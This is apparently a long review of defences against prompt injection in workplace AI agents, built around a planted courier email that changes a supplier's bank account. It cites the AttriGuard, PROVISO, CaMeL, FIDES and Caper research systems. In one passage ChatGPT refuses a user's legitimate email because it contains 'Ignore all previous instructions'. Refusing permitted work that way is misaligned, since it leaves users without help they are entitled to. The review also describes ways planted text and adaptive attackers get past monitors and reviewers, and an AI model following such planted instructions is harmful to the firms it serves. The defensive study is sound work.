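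Next, AttriGuard runs the same agent on the rewritten content. It keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged, because two unconstrained runs could differ for harmless reasons. If the agent proposes the same call again, AttriGuard allows the original call. If the agent no longer uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the agent uses the tool with different details, another model decides whether the original call still fits the user's request.

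He and colleagues define what they would ideally measure as the control effect of the content on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original content, and p₀(c) is the same probability when the content can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. A large difference suggests the content caused the call. Commercial models don't usually provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses the second run as a rough test.

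The researchers tested AttriGuard with four models on 882 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. In the main comparison, none of four standard types of attack succeeded against it, while up to 33% succeeded against an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. Against the best of the other defences they tested, it succeeded in 29.5% with Gemini and 24.6% with Llama.

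The protection made each task take about three times as long, increasing the average from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 with Llama. It can also roughly double the amount of text the agent's model has to process. The Llama agent completed about 20% fewer of the long travel-planning tasks, because harmless differences between the two runs had many chances to trigger a block. Instead of blocking a suspicious call, He and colleagues suggest asking the user about it. A system that already stages its writes could show the result of the check on the approval screen.

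All of the automated attacker's successes against AttriGuard worked the same way. The planted text only mentioned that more information was available on a website, without ordering the agent to do anything. Visiting the website seemed a reasonable part of the task, so the agent did it in both runs.

This is a serious weakness in the supplier example. After rewriting, the courier's notice might read "The text states that the packaging supplier's account number should be replaced." The clerk asked for updates from the email, so the assistant might still propose the same change. He et al. recognise this limit and exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the attacker's intended action.

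The method can also give misleading results when a change has more than one cause. If an attacker sends two notices and either is enough to produce the change, removing one at a time makes both look harmless. If the change needs both, each one looks like the only cause. AttriGuard avoids the first problem by rewriting everything at once, but the result doesn't show the manager which email was responsible.

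A test that looks for the item responsible for the harm can fail to find it. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) removes suspicious entries from an agent's memory, starting with those the agent retrieves most often, and reruns the task until the harm disappears. In three cases, a small OpenAI model kept generating identifiers for health records after the removal, apparently from medical vocabulary that had built up in its context.

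### Influence and authority

Correctly identifying what caused a write doesn't show whether anyone authorised it. A user who asks an agent to send money to Alice may expect it to look up her account number. That number has to influence the transfer, but its source has no authority to change the recipient. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They found that models responded to statements about a source's authority, but untrusted evidence still influenced the agents' actions.

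Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether causal methods confuse influence with authority. They built 24 cases in which the user authorised an action that needed a value such as an account number, and changed only whether the value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They applied a method that removes each source in turn to measure how much that source supported the action. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless move changed the method's score more than replacing the action with one the user had not authorised.

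AttriGuard had difficulty with these cases too. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning that appeared on an approval screen at those rates would give a manager no reason to suspect an attack. However, the cases are artificial, and the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions rather than letting an agent propose them. When they ran live agents on 14 ordinary benchmark tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. The method seems useful when planted text competes with the user's request, but much less useful when the user leaves details for outside content to fill in.

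In *PROVISO* (October 2026), Yan, Zhang and colleagues try to include authority in the decision. They separate trusted observations, such as the user's request and the firm's policy, from external ones, including everything the agent reads along the way. They require trusted observations to authorise the operation and its target, but allow either kind to supply the details. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B and the invoice lists account C, the agent can take the amount from the invoice but not the recipient.

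Before an action runs, PROVISO compares it with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way to continue the task. It estimates the value of each option a in a situation x:

V(x, a) = E[y(x, a) | x, a]

The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1 for how safe and useful the result is, and E is its expected value. PROVISO picks the option with the higher estimate after adjusting for how cautious it should be. It learns these estimates from examples with known outcomes, so the standard about authority guides the design, but the code does not enforce it.

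On AgentDojo, 7 of 2,516 attacks (0.28%) succeeded against PROVISO, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks under attack. This is weaker evidence about provenance than it seems, because PROVISO chose between two complete attempts at the task, both of which already used existing defences. Those defences had attack success rates of 0.20% and 0.32% in the same comparison, so the main gain was about four percentage points in completed tasks. PROVISO also received the external content as part of each attempt, not as a separate category.

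In another test, on detecting malicious skills, removing the tags that distinguish trusted from external text made almost no difference. A controlled payments test is closer to the supplier example, because the user authorised an invoice and the files the agent read sometimes contradicted it. PROVISO achieved a correct transfer in about 88% of cases and allowed an unsafe one in fewer than 0.4%. However, it had been trained on similar artificial cases, and Yan and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to it.

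The packaging supplier's new account number could also meet PROVISO's standard. The clerk authorised updates to supplier records, and the standard allows outside content to supply details such as an account number. The courier's notice didn't contradict the clerk, who never specified the correct account. Software can report that the number came from a courier, but someone at the firm has to decide whether a courier is a reliable enough source.

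### What the screen should display

Hossain and colleagues designed their screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on four principles:

- Repeat the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact action, file and recipient from the system's records, and check again if they change after review.
- State the combined effect of the action and its history in one place.
- Link every claim to the events behind it, and show gaps in the evidence as gaps.

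In the auditor example, the screen shows that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The screen does not label this a violation. The approver compares the statement with the words "summary totals only" and can open the two recorded events that support the statement.

A clear statement can still mislead if the records behind it are wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that approvers may trust a confident summary too much, and they have not yet tested whether people notice a false one. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin's study are a reason to take this risk seriously. One sentence may also be too short to explain a long history. The new screen did no better than a log when a violation depended on several linked steps. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

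For the packaging supplier's bank account, a useful screen might contain the following.

| Part of the screen | What the finance manager would see |
|---|---|
| Request | The clerk's exact words, with the clerk's name |
| Change | The supplier's name, with the old and new account numbers |
| Source | The new number appears only in an email from a courier, in text that the mail program hides |
| Connection | The courier's address does not match any contact on file for this supplier |
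| Consequence | Future payments to this supplier would go to the new account |
| Still unknown | Whether the supplier owns the account, with the telephone number that was on file before this week |

Ordinary code could fill in most of this, without any explanation from the assistant, by searching for the digits and comparing the sender's address with the supplier's record. The screen for the haulage firm's new address would look much less unusual, because the address came from a contact already on file, and the contrast would help the manager decide which change to investigate.

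The source excerpt should show the text the assistant received, since the manager could open the courier's notice and see only a delivery message. But an attacker who expects this could also include text meant to persuade the manager, such as a claim that the finance department has already confirmed the account. The screen should therefore label the excerpt as text from an outside sender and keep it separate from the facts the system has checked.

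## Which protections do not depend on a human approver?

Even the best approval screen works only if the finance manager reads it and draws the right conclusion. Other protections work whether or not anyone is paying attention. A firm can limit what its assistant can do, use ordinary code to control where data goes, or have another model review each action. The drawback is usually that the assistant completes less of its work.

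### Taking away a capability

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find a confidential file and send it out, but the theft fails if any one capability is missing.

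A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private projects, and publish changes that expose private data. He notes that vendors usually fix such flaws quickly by blocking the way data gets out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

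The trifecta concerns data theft, so it doesn't cover the packaging supplier's false bank account, which does harm without any data leaving the firm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does, because its third capability includes changing anything as well as communicating. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three capabilities in a session. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

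The clerk's task requires the assistant to read outside email, access the firm's records, and change them. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the attack, but the assistant could no longer complete the task.

| What the firm removes | Why the attack fails | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only trusted senders and never opens the courier's notice | Updates from new contacts |
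| Access to sensitive systems | The assistant can't reach the supplier records | Help with finding and comparing existing entries |
| Changes and outside messages | The assistant can't edit the bank account | Automatic entry, so the clerk types in every change |

These protections are weaker in practice than they look in the table. A list of trusted senders might include the courier. If the assistant can only list the changes, the clerk might copy the false account number from the list. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

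A firm can also restrict a capability without removing it. Meta's example is a travel assistant that opens only web addresses it received from trusted sources, never ones it constructed itself. This restriction would have blocked the leak from Atlassian's Rovo, which put stolen data into an address on the attacker's website. An agent's capabilities can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent could research a supplier online, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal records.

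But firms often buy a workspace assistant for the same capabilities that create the danger. In such cases, Meta usually falls back on human approval, and it recognises that users may confirm a warning blindly.

### Google's layers

Gemini in Google Workspace can read outside content, reach private data and make changes, so Google uses several defences at once. Gavish describes some that use fixed rules. The system asks the user to confirm certain actions, cleans up web addresses, and restricts which tools the assistant can use in combination. Google keeps these rules in a central policy engine, so it can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, to block a pattern of text for example, without waiting to retrain a model.

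Other layers use language models instructed to look for attacks and classifiers trained on them. Google also trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers paid for their reports, and public sources. Its security teams reproduce each attack and generate variants, then use some for training and keep others for testing. Google measures the effect of a new defence by attacking products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence turned on and off.

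Gavish reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much protection any layer adds. Testing on variants of known attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to new kinds of attack.

Several imperfect layers can be strong if they fail independently. If three layers each miss a share m₁, m₂ and m₃ of attacks, the share that passes all three is:

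P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1% if their failures were independent. But an attack worded as an ordinary request from a colleague might fool a classifier, a reviewing model and the assistant for the same reason, and the combined miss rate would then be much closer to 10%. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, its link filter and the browser's restrictions on images, using a different method for each.

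### Fixing the plan before reading

Information-flow control doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. It labels data by source and sensitivity, and ordinary code restricts where the labelled data can go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes one such system, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted content. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. For the clerk's request, the plan might be:

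1. Find the emails that arrived since Monday.
2. Have the other model extract any supplier name, field and new value from each email.
3. Stage each change in the supplier records.

One model writes the plan, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it and makes the tool calls. A second model reads the emails but can't call tools or send instructions back to the planning model. If an email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the assistant won't send it, because the plan has no step that sends email.

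Willison proposed separating the two models. Separation alone protects the plan but not the data passing through it, so CaMeL also attaches tags to every value. One tag lists the value's sources, and another lists who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could let the assistant email a contract only to people who already have permission to read it.

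*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on the AgentDojo benchmark than three common defences: removing tools the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text for the model, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. According to the paper, the loss in completed tasks was "comparatively modest" and should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

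According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), outside content can't derail the plan as long as the model that reads that content has no control over which steps run. The design therefore can't handle tasks in which an untrusted document specifies the actions and their order, such as working through a to-do list from a colleague. Ma and colleagues found that these tasks were also the easiest to attack.

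Researchers have since extended CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* applies it to agents that operate a computer, and *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers multi-agent systems, where text planted in a database can pass from the agent that searches it to the agent that coordinates the work. Michael and Roesner point out that CaMeL's policies are part of the system's design and that nobody has extended it to let individual users set their own.

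### Labels that travel with the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. FIDES tracks whether each piece of data is trusted and who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine as well:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

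writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann and Ben are allowed to read one document, and Ben and Cara another, only Ben is allowed to read a summary of both. But anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the summary, so one untrusted email among the sources makes the summary untrusted.

FIDES can check two rules before each tool call. The first allows an action with real consequences only if the choice of tool and all the details of the call came from trusted data. The second allows information to go only to people with permission to read it. With an ordinary agent, these rules would block most useful work as soon as the agent read an email.

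FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. It stores the text under a name, such as "email 1 body", and the model can use that name in a tool call without seeing the text. If a user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the model can make the tool calls without reading the emails.

Some tasks require the planning model to know something about the content. To find out whether an email requests a meeting, FIDES can have an isolated model read it and answer only "yes" or "no". The attacker may control the answer, but a single "yes" or "no" is too short to contain an instruction. FIDES can then have the isolated model extract the date and participants and pass them to the calendar under another name. A firm has to relax the strict rule to allow this, because both the answer and the meeting details come from an untrusted email.

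Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the rules, none succeeded against either. The next table gives the share of tasks each completed without an attack.

| Agent using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
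| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The averages across the four areas are about 84%, 42% and 50%. FIDES recovered some of the work that the rules had blocked, but security still greatly reduced task completion, partly because GPT-4o made mistakes in handling named values. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

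A better model can't recover all of the tasks lost to the rules, because many of the banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent. In Costa's classification, about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks, were ones where the right steps depended on content the assistant had to read.

The count of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers reclassified them after checking by hand. Across the systems they tested, they excluded from the successes any actions that the rules blocked, actions that the rules permitted, and attacks that altered text without changing the agent's steps or leaking confidential data. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used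 it. A firm has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear, and the rules give no protection if the firm trusts the wrong field.

### A false value in a permitted field

An attack that changes only a value can be as serious as one that changes the plan. In CaMeL's plan for the clerk's request, step 2 extracts changes from the emails. The courier's notice contains a supplier name, a field and a new account number, so the model that reads it might extract them as instructed. Step 3 would then stage the false account number, even though the attacker had not altered the plan.

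Costa and colleagues recognise a milder form of this limit, in which an email could make the isolated model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver to the right person. They suggest a stricter rule that requires both the choice of an action and its details to be trusted. If the stationery supplier and the haulage firm both wrote from addresses that the clerk's firm has on file, whether this rule helps the clerk depends on how the firm writes it.

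| Rule for a change to a supplier's record | New telephone number | New postal address | False bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every detail must come from trusted data, which excludes email | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Only the choice of action must be trusted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The change must come from a contact on file for that supplier | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Only the last rule is useful here. Somebody has to write it, because it is specific to suppliers and neither CaMeL nor FIDES can generate it alone. The code can then enforce it using CaMeL's source tags, but the assistant would have to process each email separately so that each value had a single source.

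The rule depends on knowing who sent an email. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which makes it harder to impersonate a contact. But an attacker who has broken into the packaging supplier's mailbox would pass the check. Information-flow control can't establish who owns the account, only where the account number came from.

### Models as reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that accepts or rejects proposed actions in place of a person. A firm can use one when it can't write a precise rule in advance. The best-known example is auto mode in Claude Code. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

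*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes auto mode, which lets the agent read and edit files within the project. Auto mode sends shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to a two-stage classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so text planted in a web page or file doesn't reach it directly. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

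Hiding the results protects the reviewer but also deprives it of evidence. Such a reviewer would receive the clerk's request and a call to change the packaging supplier's account, but nothing showing that the number came from a courier. The finance manager is in much the same position with a bare approval request. Letting the reviewer read the emails would supply the evidence, but would also let the attacker try to influence its decision.

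A reviewer also can't always tell what a command does from its text alone. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, a file in the project redefines the same command so that it deletes the source code and its history.

The Caper system runs a command before judging it. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, disconnects the network and runs the command while recording what happens. Software then reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and access to passwords or keys. A language model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

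The researchers tested Caper and six existing systems on two sets of coding tasks. One set had 682 tasks, including 275 with planted instructions. The other had 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each of these 102 tasks had a harmless version that was identical except for the tool's code.

| System | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
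|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the reviewing model could observe the effects, it stopped most of the damage and blocked fewer of the harmless twins than when it could not. When the same model had the whole conversation but no report, 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it had to predict the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, far less than people needed with any of Hossain's four screens.

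In the comparison with auto mode, the agent and the reviewing model came from other companies, so it did not test the product as Anthropic sells it. Wu and colleagues also created the second set of tasks themselves, and ran each system once on each task. More importantly, they did not test Caper against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could make a tool behave well during the trial run, delay the damage, spread it over several commands, or put text in the report to influence the reviewer. The reviewing model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which did poorly against planted instructions in Anthropic's comparison.

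Only part of this approach would work for a workspace assistant. A system can't send an email as a trial and then take it back. It could apply a bulk update to a copy of the customer database and show that 400 records changed when the user asked to change only one. But a trial run of the bank account change would show only that the account number changed, which the tool call already shows.

### Stricter without seeing better

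A reviewer can also read the agent's own account of its work, but the account may affect how strict the reviewer is more than how well it judges. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single criterion. The evidence always included a customer review that exposed the error. The researchers varied how much the assistant said about its checking, from nothing to a detailed account that claimed to have verified the criterion the recommendation broke. They also varied whether each review came with the name of the restaurant it described.

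A convincing account did not fool the reviewing models, although the researchers had expected that it might. When the restaurant reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, a detailed account reduced missed errors from 1.4% to 0% but raised the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected from 39% to 60%. The account mostly made the models stricter, since their ability to tell correct from incorrect recommendations hardly changed (d′ was 2.42 without an account and 2.66 with a detailed one).

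Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of each mistake. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the detailed account prevents 7 missed errors and adds 105 false alarms. It is worthwhile only if a missed error costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. In an office where only 2 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful, the same rates would give a very different answer:

break-even cost ratio = (0.21 × 998) / (0.014 × 2) ≈ 7,500

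Unlike a wrong calendar entry, a false bank account could conceivably cost a firm 7,500 times as much as the few minutes of staff time it takes to check a legitimate change. A firm would probably turn off an automated reviewer that rejected 60% of legitimate changes.

The effect varied by model. With unlabelled reviews, the false alarm rate of one open-weight model, Qwen3-Next 80B, rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most detailed one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name, which showed which evidence belonged to which claim, reduced false alarms in every model. With the most detailed account, it lowered Qwen's rate from 96% to 65%. Qwen's confidence gave no useful warning of errors, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly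 accepted one.

These rates don't transfer to a workspace assistant. Nineteen restaurant choices are a small sample. The error was always visible, whereas an attacker tries to hide it, and nobody planted instructions aimed at the reviewers. A firm should test a reviewer on legitimate work as well as on attacks, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting a lot of legitimate work too.

### Who should decide?

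Wang and colleagues argue that people have to remain part of the decision because only they can supply intent. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify what the user would accept, and a more capable model can't recover the missing information. They cite research in which letting agents ask the user questions improved task success by up to 74%.

They also object that automated review is circular, because planted text that misleads the assistant may also mislead the model that checks it. Making both models more capable doesn't remove this problem. They prefer that people state their intent directly. For example, code can instantly check a rule that the agent may read only files in the project folder, without a model having to interpret it.

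The main argument for automated reviewers is that people review badly, especially when tired, and a model doesn't tire after fifty requests. Nearly seven in eight of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and they did worse late in a session. Their result isn't directly comparable with the 17% of cases that Anthropic's classifier missed, because the testers were shown a planted command, while the classifier figure comes from real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Nobody has shown that an automated reviewer does better than a careful person on the same workspace changes.

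Wang and colleagues accept that approval works badly now. They compare it with browser security warnings, which most people once ignored. People made better decisions after researchers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice the default. This is a reasonable argument for redesigning approval, but it doesn't show that approval can become good enough to stop a well-disguised attack.

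Their argument from industry practice is already dated. In their survey, which ended in April 2026, they found no product that trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but Claude Code's auto mode, now the default, uses a classifier to make many of those decisions. The circularity argument is stronger, though how strong depends on what the reviewer reads. A reviewer that never sees outside content is harder to attack, and one that can only block actions does limited harm if an attacker fools it.

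Knowing the user's intent also settles less than either side of the dispute suggests. Only the clerk can say whether an email should be enough to change a supplier's bank details. But even if the clerk says it is, neither the clerk nor a model can work out from the request who owns the new account, so someone has to get that fact from outside the conversation.

Michael and Roesner found that the five products they tested either asked for approval constantly or used automatic review that users could hardly inspect or control. Automatic review can also be too strict. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", it refused because of OpenAI's safety checks, even though the request came from the user.

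Michael and Roesner also examined 21 research proposals for letting users set permissions. They checked whether each proposal required little work from the user, used formally precise rules, and always made the same enforcement decision in the same case. No proposal fully met all three criteria, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

### Dividing the decisions

A more promising arrangement uses code for questions that a rule can settle and sends uncertain cases to a person, along with the evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with automated filtering before human judgement. They cite RTBAS, a system that asks for approval according to risk. In its tests, RTBAS prevented all targeted attacks and reduced completed tasks by only 2%, but Wang and colleagues found no product that used it.

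AutoPermissions predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure of safety here. A program that approved every request, including every attack, would match users' decisions on at least 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

Information-flow control could make the number of uncertain cases manageable. In Costa's tests, turning on the rules cut the ordinary agent's completion of office tasks from 75.0% to 37.0%. FIDES dropped only from 63.5% to 59.0%, because it had kept most untrusted text away from the planning model. If the system asked a person whenever a rule blocked an action, an assistant built like FIDES would presumably ask much less often. This inference is rough, since FIDES also failed more tasks for other reasons and the researchers did not test it with approvers. A later system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and lets users override its default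 rules, but Michael and Roesner think it still requires too much of users.

Of the clerk's three changes, code could accept the haulage firm's new address because it came from an authenticated contact on file. Code could hold the bank account number because it came from a courier, and send it to the finance manager with its source. An automated reviewer could then look for anything odd in the changes that the rules allow. The clerk's firm could let this reviewer refer more changes to the manager but never release a change that a rule has held, which would limit the damage if an attacker fooled it.

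The stationery supplier's telephone number needs more care than the address, because the firm may later call it to confirm new bank details. The code could accept the new number for ordinary use while keeping the old one for confirming payments, at least until someone verifies the change.

A firm should probably hold every change to a supplier's bank account, even one requested from the supplier's usual address, because an attacker may control that mailbox. Code can block the change until the manager records a call to the supplier, but it can't verify that the manager made the call.
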